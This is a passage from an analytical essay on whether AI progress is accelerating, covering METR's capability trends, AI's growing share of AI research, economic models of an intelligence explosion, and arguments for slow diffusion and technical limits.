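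On METR's logarithmic chart, a one-off change in the growth rate puts a kink in a straight line, while continuing acceleration keeps bending the line upwards. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, the curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It has seen no levelling off, but growth could still be in the early stage of an S-curve.

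Most of the public evidence fits a one-time increase in the growth rate around 2024, followed by steady exponential growth. The best evidence of continuing acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, where METR worked from August to October 2026. METR found that the company's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

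Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models in METR's data could alone fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the same data and preferred a mixture, in which Anthropic's progress jumped at Mythos and then continued 1.63 times as fast as before.

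It is much less certain that AI progress as a whole sped up. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and Epoch AI's index, which tracks the best public model from any company, shows no comparable speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI"), METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that an index of easily checked tasks could exaggerate the improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter from the report.

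Models released over the next year should make the answer clearer. The trend in METR's Anthropic data is now about 29 points a year, up from roughly 15. If Mythos was mostly a jump, the rate should fall back towards 15, and by late 2027 the trend would be about 14 points below where it would be if the faster rate continued. By Naam's rule, that gap is nearly three doublings of the time horizon, which is large enough to detect even with such rough measures.

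## Whether AI research speeds itself up

METR credited most of Anthropic's faster progress to the company's use of AI in its own research. If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating even without more researchers or chips. Kurzweil's law and Good's intelligence explosion both depend on the premise that better tools raise the rate of improvement. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster. For them, he wrote, "One year would be like a millennium", and they would use that time to become even more intelligent.

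Better tools don't guarantee that progress accelerates, because the difficulty of finding further improvements may grow faster than the tools improve. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

### An equation for research

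Economists describe the contest between better tools and harder problems with an equation that goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, R is research effort, and δ is a constant. λ measures the gain from more effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team keeps the technology growing at a constant percentage rate. If β is 1, the same team adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage growth rate falls as the technology improves.

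Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(1/A)·dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(−β)

While people do the research, research effort R depends on how many of them companies hire. Suppose instead that AI does all of it, and that doubling A also doubles R, for instance because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as A grows only if λ exceeds β. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), which is an increase of about 23% if λ is 0.3 above β and a decrease of about 19% if λ is 0.3 below it.

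These percentages compound, so their effect is larger than it first appears. The table shows the total time for a series of doublings if the first one takes a year.

| λ − β | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 3.4 years | 4.7 years | 5.2 years |
| 0 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| −0.3 | 7.9 years | 30 years | 273 years |

With a gap of +0.3, the equation reaches infinity after 5.3 years, which cannot happen in practice. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time each round of the feedback loop takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. In the table's top row, the twentieth doubling takes about a week, but developers currently need months to train a new system from scratch. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while without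 heading for infinity.

Kurzweil's first model is the boundary case, because λ and β are both 1 if its computing speed counts as research effort. He therefore allowed for ideas getting harder to find, but assumed that the tools improve exactly fast enough to compensate. The result is ordinary exponential growth, which needn't be explosive. A post on the Princeton CITP blog gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, which grows exponentially without ever producing a "wealth explosion". Kurzweil got his acceleration by adding rising spending. Without it, growth would accelerate if λ were slightly above β and slow down if λ were slightly below.

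### Ideas that get harder to find

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that research effort had risen while research productivity, the progress made per unit of effort, had fallen across a range of industries, products and firms. In their most famous example, the research effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

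This finding shows that β is greater than zero, but it does not rule out accelerating returns, which depend on whether λ exceeds β. The same data can help to answer that question. When growth is steady, the gain from added effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so the ratio λ/β equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so the ratio was about five.

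A ratio of five is far above the threshold of one. If each doubling of chip density had also doubled the effort going into chip research, progress would have accelerated sharply. That didn't happen because people did most of the research, and the number of engineers doesn't double when the number of transistors on a chip does. AI would change this because companies could copy the researchers. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion. The ratio depends on the unit, though, and would probably be much lower if A measured how useful chips are instead of how many transistors they hold.

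Progress can accelerate even without that. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that writing, printing and digital networks let people share results and work in parallel, which can outweigh the rising effort each improvement requires.

### Estimates for AI software

For AI, the usual measure of A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers find a way to reach the same capability with half the training compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) start from an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. They think research effort has also roughly tripled every year, because the leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold annually and the supply of chips grew 3.3-fold. That puts λ/β at about 1, the boundary value.

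They also list other estimates of algorithmic progress, and the ratio depends heavily on which one is used. The last column of the table assumes that effort tripled each year in every case.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Initial training, the estimate they use | 3-fold | 1.0 |
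| All of model development, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All of model development, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Research effort is also hard to measure. Counting published papers on language models, for example, leaves out ideas that came from other branches of AI.

The most prominent recent case for acceleration assumes higher returns. In September 2026, the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and 18 others published a paper, which GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises. The paper draws on historical data from three areas of AI research, where central estimates of λ/β run from about 1.2 to 1.9, according to Dong (董), in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* ("'AI godfather' Hinton's first paper on recursive self-improvement"). It estimates that progress could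 become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI took over all of the research and these returns persisted.

The simple equation gives a similar answer. If λ exceeds β by 0.3 and algorithmic efficiency initially triples every year, progress becomes ten times faster after about eleven doublings, or 2.7 years. The paper's shorter time is plausible because full automation would itself add a huge amount of effort. Dong reports the paper's estimate that a leading company's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the few thousand people who do this work now.

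The main weakness of both calculations is that they require the returns to persist for so long. Eleven doublings would improve algorithmic efficiency about 2,000-fold. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold over the following seven years. Nobody knows whether human or AI researchers could find another 2,000-fold improvement.

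### How much of the research AI already does

The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. It uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without anyone involved. At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, where AI collaborates under close direction, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records.

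Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the index the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. But the index measures Claude's share of the work, which doesn't directly show how much faster research goes. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of the staff's time and now take none. The other 74% still takes as long as before, so research goes only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. It could be lower if Claude leads some work that nobody would otherwise have done.

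Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has reached it, because Claude now produces code faster than people can review it. Under this law, the last tasks to be automated matter most, because automating 90% of the work makes research at most ten times faster, while automating 99% raises that maximum to a hundred times.

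Choosing what to work on could be one of those last tasks. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This is some evidence against the view that AI will lack good research judgement for a long time, though it comes from the company's own test.

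OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. GovAI's summary goes further and describes OpenAI's systems as "routinely completing" such tasks. That description is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's estimate for October of 35% success on tasks of four to eight hours. The intern presumably does much better on carefully defined tasks.

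OpenAI's researchers found the agents worth using. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily AI use rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guessed that the jump came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

This evidence is compatible with two very different views. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025. Its report says that some observers think fully automated AI research is on the way, while others see "a mundane extension of existing software tools". Compilers and search engines also sped up AI research without anyone expecting them to cause an intelligence explosion.

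### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to settle this by measuring the strength of the loop. They avoid the popular term "recursive self-improvement", because, as a research note by METR (2026) explains, some people apply it to any feedback from AI into AI research and others only to fully autonomous or faster-than-exponential growth. Instead they ask whether AI capabilities could keep accelerating if people, chips and other outside inputs stayed fixed. The answer depends on three quantities:

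1. (Research to algorithms) This is λ/β, which they put at about 1.
2. (Algorithms to capability) Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. (Capability to research) Each extra point makes research more productive by some percentage, which nobody has measured directly.

The second figure looks about right. It implies that the best score on the index should rise by 16 points in a year when algorithmic efficiency triples and training compute quadruples, and the score has been rising by about 15 points a year.

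Together, the first two figures imply that the loop sustains itself if one extra point makes research about 15% more productive. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency would then roughly double research effort, as the simple equation assumed. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

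The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scores 16 points lower than Opus 4.8, and studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough.

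They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in METR's own survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. METR had also reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

The conclusion is less robust to different estimates of the returns to research. If λ/β is 1.9, the top of the range in the paper by Hinton and the others, each point needs to add only about 8%, so even the 9% estimate would be enough. The two papers therefore differ mostly in their estimates of λ/β, which nobody can yet measure well.

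Spending is another way to estimate the third quantity. A company that budgets sensibly spends on each input roughly in proportion to what more of it would contribute. Cunningham and colleagues cite data implying that one extra point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of a model. For one point to raise total research effort by 15%, running AI models would have to account for at least half of research spending. No company has published that share. It is probably well below half, but OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

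Even a weak loop can speed up research. When a company puts thousands of agents to work, R jumps and so does the growth rate. If the loop is too weak to sustain itself, the boost fades as ideas get harder to find, unless the company keeps adding effort. METR found that Anthropic's progress became 1.9 times as fast, but Anthropic was adding AI labour throughout, so the finding is compatible with a weak loop. If Naam is right that part of the speed-up was catching up with competitors, the loop contributed even less.

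Cunningham and colleagues also expect the loop to get stronger, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In METR's note, two of them write that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". Forecasters took a similar view in August 2025, before most of this evidence existed. METR asked them for the chance that growth in effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, said 8%.

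A stronger loop could still run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can pick the low fruit very quickly, but this doesn't show that it can reach the rest. Some code also has limited room for improvement. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

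METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had already made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that METR estimated the human cost of a further 1% improvement at about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, with most of the time spent on ideas that failed. METR then had six AI models start from a highly optimised version, each with a budget of up to $10,000, which would buy an improvement of about 4% at the human rate. The agents made only small contributions.

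### Experiments need computing power

Kurzweil's thousand scientists might think a thousand times faster, but their experiments would not speed up as much. Researchers test a new training method mostly by training models with it, which takes a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other preparatory work, and only 10% for the final training of the models it released.

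How much this limits an explosion depends on how well researchers can make do with fewer experiments. Suppose a company gets a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips. If extra thought can partly replace experiments, and research effort is the square root of labour times computing, effort rises 32-fold. But if every result takes equal time thinking and waiting for experiments, and neither can replace the other, effort less than doubles.

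Even in the more favourable of these cases, where only the labour half of research effort grows with A, R grows with the square root of A, so growth accelerates only if λ/β exceeds 2. The central estimates, which range from 1.2 to 1.9, all fall below that. Researchers' salaries may account for only about a third of the cost of training a model, and if the labour share is a third, the ratio has to exceed 3.

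Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, take the objection seriously but think there are ways around it. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing that experiments need. If training a model of a given capability takes half as much computing, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that capability. The computing half of research effort then grows with A as well, and the threshold for λ/β returns to 1. Researchers could also test ideas on smaller models, choose their experiments more carefully, and improve existing systems instead of spending months training new ones from scratch.

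This reply works only if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The estimates of algorithmic progress give some reason to doubt that they can, because efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many important improvements appear only at the largest scale, and that scale keeps growing, researchers will keep needing enormous experiments however efficient their algorithms become.

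The supply of chips can also grow, because better AI brings in revenue that companies can spend on more computing. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, which could support acceleration even if software improvements alone couldn't. But this loop is slower, because it requires manufacturing chips and building data centres and power supplies.

Attempts to estimate how far labour can replace computing in AI research have so far been inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare the results, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

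## Arguments and evidence for a slow pace

Apart from a shortage of computing for experiments, most reasons to expect AI to change the world slowly belong to three views. People who stress diffusion think AI may improve quickly but organisations need decades to use it well. People who stress economic bottlenecks think even widespread use would raise output slowly, because the tasks AI can't do will hold back the rest. People who stress technical limits doubt that current methods, or the money and chips behind them, can take AI to human level.

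Evidence for one of these views doesn't necessarily support the others. A low rate of adoption, for example, doesn't mean the models are weak. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas answer "Probably not", although they believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening.

### From method to product to habit

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the best-known case for slow diffusion. It distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and diffusion. In slides on the paper, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of a product. He divides diffusion into early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps with AI, and adaptation, when people change how they do things to suit the technology. Each step has its own speed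 limit. Tests of a model measure only the first step, and Narayanan warns that they don't show whether products are useful.

They mainly compare AI to electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Replacing the engine with a big electric motor brought little gain. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of materials, which required new buildings and new skills. Electricity supplied about 5% of the power in American factories in 1900 and didn't pass half until around 1920, almost forty years after Edison opened his first power station.

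The comparison with factory electrification is weaker for early adoption than for the reorganisation that follows. A factory owner had to buy electric motors, but an office worker can start using a chatbot on a computer the firm already owns. Reorganising a hospital or an insurance company around AI could still take as long as rebuilding a factory.

*AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 follow-up by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that no capability threshold will bring sudden effects. If so, Kurzweil could be right about human-level AI in 2029, and the economy of 2030 might still look much like that of 2028.

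*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that *AI as Normal Technology* is probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that gradual early effects don't make AI similar to earlier technologies. This is a fair point, because an S-curve starts slowly whether its ceiling is low or high.

### What firms have done so far

*The pause before the gale*, a February 2026 newsletter, quotes a Morgan Stanley estimate that only about 10% of firms were using AI regularly in late 2025. The US Census Bureau's survey put the share at 22% by the summer of 2026, but the two figures don't show that use doubled, because the Bureau had widened its question from the use of AI in producing goods or services to its use in any business function. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight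 months on the wider question.

If the share of American firms using AI keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach half by 2031. If it follows an S-curve instead, with the ratio of users to non-users growing at its recent rate, it will reach half around the end of 2029. Either would be much faster than the electrification of factories. But a firm can count as a user because one department drafts emails with a chatbot, so the survey mostly measures early adoption.

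Profits are a better measure of adaptation. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. We would expect this if diffusion is slow, but larger gains at firms that had already reported some would not change the share.

The gap between activity and results is clearest in programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If coding became 2.8 times as fast and everything else took as long as before, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding had been only about 36% of the work. The lack of a matching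 rise in downloads suggests that demand for new software is also a limit.

National statistics can't yet show how much AI has affected productivity. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) points out that GDP data can overstate AI's immediate contribution, by counting the huge spending on equipment, and understate its wider benefits. Companies also often record the cost of training models as an operating expense instead of an investment.

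### Revenue, and AI that installs itself

People who expect fast diffusion reply that customers are already paying a great deal for AI. Sherwood News's *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources for its latest figure, and Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) cites a single source.

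If both reports are right, the two companies' combined revenue is about $135 billion a year, or roughly 0.4% of the US economy. That share is small, but the revenue is growing very fast. If it tripled every year for three more years, it would reach about $3.6 trillion, or nearly 12% of the economy's present size. So by 2029, either revenue growth will have slowed sharply or AI will be clearly visible in the national accounts.

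Another reply is that AI can help with its own adoption. An AI agent can read a company's manuals, write the software that connects it to old databases and explain the new system to the staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. The newsletter *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* predicts quick diffusion and a big wave of productivity growth, and invites readers to bet against it. Agents could shorten the technical part of adaptation, but they still fail too often to do it unsupervised, and they can't authorize their own access to patients' records or decide who is liable for a mistake.

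Sceptics about a technology's economic effects have also been badly wrong before. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. He thought the internet's growth would slow because most people have nothing to say to each other. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* replies that the United States was already well into a productivity boom driven by information technology. Firms were using the internet to reorganise their supply chains and find customers, and later research found that households gained a lot from online shopping and good internet connections. Krugman had judged the internet by only one use, conversation. But the productivity boom was temporary, so it is a poor precedent for expecting AI to raise growth permanently.

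The claim that profits and finished products lag far behind the use of AI still holds in late 2026, but it looks doubtful that adoption itself will take several decades.

### When half the tasks become free

The bottleneck argument would apply even if every firm adopted AI tomorrow. Suppose a product needs two kinds of work in fixed proportions, and each takes half the workers' time. If AI learns to do one kind for free, and the workers who did it move to the other kind, twice as many people do that work and output doubles. Output can't rise further, however good AI becomes at its half. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to an economy instead of a research team.

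Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption. Economists measure how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when proportions are fixed. If tasks that account for a share s of costs become free, and σ is below one, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks that become free | Output if σ = 0 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
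|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The bottleneck view therefore allows for large effects from AI. Doubling output over twenty years would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, which has averaged about 2% per person in the United States. But under this view, growth can't be unlimited while any essential share of the work still depends on people. The economist William Nordhaus, in his work on an economic singularity, gives the example of an aircraft's crew. Cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles labour productivity, while removing the last pilot raises it without limit.

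*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) builds on an observation by the economist William Baumol. As some goods become cheap, people spend more of their income on the things that don't, so sectors with slow productivity growth come to dominate the economy. Growth can therefore stay steady even when nearly everything is automated, and the same effect can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

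Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how strong this effect has been. In their model, a machine can completely replace a person within a task, but tasks can't easily replace one another. A firm switches to the machine when the two cost the same, so it gains nothing at first. It gains later because machines improve faster than people, by at least five percentage points a year in their data. After twenty years of a five-point difference, work that would cost $100 by hand costs about $38 by machine. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, almost none of the productivity growth since then would have occurred.

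When they run the model forward, growth accelerates for at least 75 years and eventually reaches 5% a year or more, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. A version in which income becomes infinite at a finite date gives much the same results for the first 75 years as one in which people always keep a few tasks.

Those figures come from a January draft that Jones and Tonetti marked "very preliminary", partly because they had asked ChatGPT to estimate how much work each sector had automated. They released a later version in November. Between the two versions, Jones (2026) stressed in *AI与我们的经济未来* ("AI and our economic future"), a translation of his article for economists, that slowing AI's effects doesn't mean eliminating them. He thinks AI is still likely to change the economy profoundly over decades. Anthropic approached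 him when the article was already in proof, and he took leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic from the end of June.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that innovation improves all tasks from one common stock of ideas. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* points out that in practice companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. As other tasks become almost free, most spending falls on the remaining ones, so the reward for automating them keeps rising. This objection is strong where the obstacle is technical, such as a robot's clumsy hands, but much weaker where it is a licensing rule, a court or a customer who wants a human being. In Patel's interview *What remains scarce after AGI?*, Imas expects customers' preference for humans to matter, because for some services the presence of a person is part of what people pay for. Patel doubts that such services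 could make up much of an economy in which machines can physically do everything else.

EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes research by Teresa Fort and her co-authors, who conclude that firms' growth has slowed for reasons common to all firms, whatever ideas they have, and that a lack of good ideas isn't holding growth back. If that is right, millions of AI researchers could produce a great many inventions without causing a productivity boom.

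### How much growth to expect

Forecasts of double-digit growth are common at AI companies. Moll and Imas cite Amodei's suggestion of 10% to 15% a year and an Anthropic researcher's advice to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s. They propose that people first ask how much richer they expect to be in fifteen years. Even becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty.

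They accept that standard growth theory allows an explosion, and show that an ordinary textbook model can produce one. But they think it depends on five assumptions all holding:

1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that are automated.
3. Someone can buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI doesn't cause cyberattacks that destroy much of the value.
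5. Automated research makes technology itself improve explosively.

If each of the five conditions had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, all five would hold only 17% of the time. But they aren't independent, because explosive technological progress would also speed up automation and perhaps improve defences against cyberattacks, so the real chance could be considerably higher. It is also debatable whether 10% growth requires all five.

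Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline, which they say "would already be massive". They have also made a public bet, which they win if American growth per person stays below 15% in every year through 2033. They could therefore win even if growth reached 12%, a rate they consider extremely unlikely.

Economists as a group are less dismissive of AI's potential to raise growth than their reputation at AI companies suggests. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports a poll on whether AI would substantially raise growth in income per person over ten years. With responses weighted by confidence, 46% of the American panel agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed.

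The lowest estimates of AI's effect on productivity come from multiplying the share of tasks that AI can do by the share of those worth automating and by the saving on each. Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate used about 20%, 23% and 14%, which gives a total productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over a decade. Jones and Tonetti note that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of those inputs and found a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year instead. Reasonable alternative inputs change the estimate tenfold, so it doesn't justify much confidence, and the tools available in 2024 are a poor guide to what AI agents can do now.

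### Nordhaus's tests and Quiggin's knife-edge

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked what the economy should look like if explosive growth were approaching. He defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year. In an earlier draft, he ran six tests on data up to about 2014.

| What should be happening | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (elasticity above one) | Unclear | None |
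| Productivity growth is rising | No | None |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | About a century away |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | None |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Yes | More than a century away |
| Unmeasured gains from computing appear in other industries | No | None |

The dates come from linear extrapolation. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's share was around 40% and rising by about half a percentage point a year, so at that rate it would reach 80% around 2100. Kurzweil objects to this kind of extrapolation, because in an explosion the share would rise faster and faster. The simulated economy also looks fairly ordinary for decades before it takes off. The tests were therefore good evidence that no explosion had begun by 2014, but they couldn't give much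 warning of one, and they predate today's AI. *Are we approaching the singularity*, a forum post, treats the results as evidence against a singularity soon but still gives one a meaningful probability.

Quiggin raised a similar question in his review of Kurzweil's book, *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005). He reprinted it in *The Singularity has been postponed* because the exchange about Moll and Imas's essay reminded him that it already contained the relevant analysis. The review points out a paradox. Computing was improving astonishingly fast, but the book had still taken six weeks to reach him in Australia, as it would have in his great-grandfather's day.

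Quiggin saw two possible outcomes of ever cheaper computing. Computers might do mostly the same things at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth would fade. Or digital methods might take over one activity after another, as they had with music and photography, and each would then improve at the pace of Moore's law. The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing. As computing gets cheaper, total spending on it grows if a 1% fall in price raises the quantity people buy by more than 1%, and shrinks if the quantity rises by less. Quiggin calls this a knife-edge because only an elasticity very close to one keeps the economy on its familiar path.

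Over a couple of decades, whether the elasticity of demand for computing is slightly above or below one matters less than the term "knife edge" suggests. If computing becomes a thousand times cheaper in twenty years, an elasticity of 1.2 raises spending on it about fourfold, and an elasticity of 0.8 cuts it to a quarter. Either change would matter a great deal to the computer industry, but an industry that makes up a few per cent of the economy could grow fourfold without causing a singularity.

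In 2005 John Quiggin thought the elasticity was slightly above one and wouldn't rule out unprecedented growth. His latest post, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), applies the same test to AI and considers two scenarios. In the first, superintelligent agents take over the economy. In the second, AI transforms fields such as coding and mathematics but leaves many others unchanged, and investors lose most of the money they put into data centres. He finds the second "a bit more plausible" and links to a chart showing that spending on tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for, is flattening.

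The revenue figures suggest the opposite. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, while the price of a given level of capability has fallen at least ninefold. This looks like a price elasticity of demand well above one, but customers are also buying better products than they were a year ago, which would raise spending at any elasticity. A better test would be whether spending on AI keeps growing when the models stop improving for a while.

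### Whether language models can get there

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects both fast forecasts and the method behind them. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports that he calls language models "not a viable path". He thinks an intelligent system has to learn how the physical world works, largely from observation, and use that knowledge to plan.

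One of Yann LeCun's best-known arguments is that errors compound. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each step, its chance of completing n steps correctly is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1%, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. But this assumes that no mistake can be repaired. An agent that tests its own code and catches and fixes nine errors in ten has an effective error rate of 0.1%, and it completes 500 steps 61% of the time. METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete by how long the tasks take people. That length has grown from minutes to hours, so models either make fewer mistakes or recover from more of them.

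Some of LeCun's examples of what language models can't learn also look weaker now. In January 2022, he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that an object on a table obviously moves when you push the table, but that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By the following year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. This shows how hard it is to name a specific thing that training on text will never produce. It doesn't refute his view that language models lack a proper understanding of the world, since a right answer needn't come from the kind of knowledge he has in mind. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes Patel on a similar change. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026, Patel writes, one had solved a famous open problem in mathematics in 88 hours.

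An objection from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has held up better. He has long argued that neural networks do well on cases like those they were trained on and fail unpredictably on others, so more training won't make them reliable. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that in September he disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. OpenAI's own research data give him some support, because the length of tasks its agents can do reliably seems to have barely grown in 2026, though METR's tests show no such lag. There is good evidence that current systems are unreliable at long, messy tasks, as Marcus says, but not that they will remain so.

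### Money, chips and power

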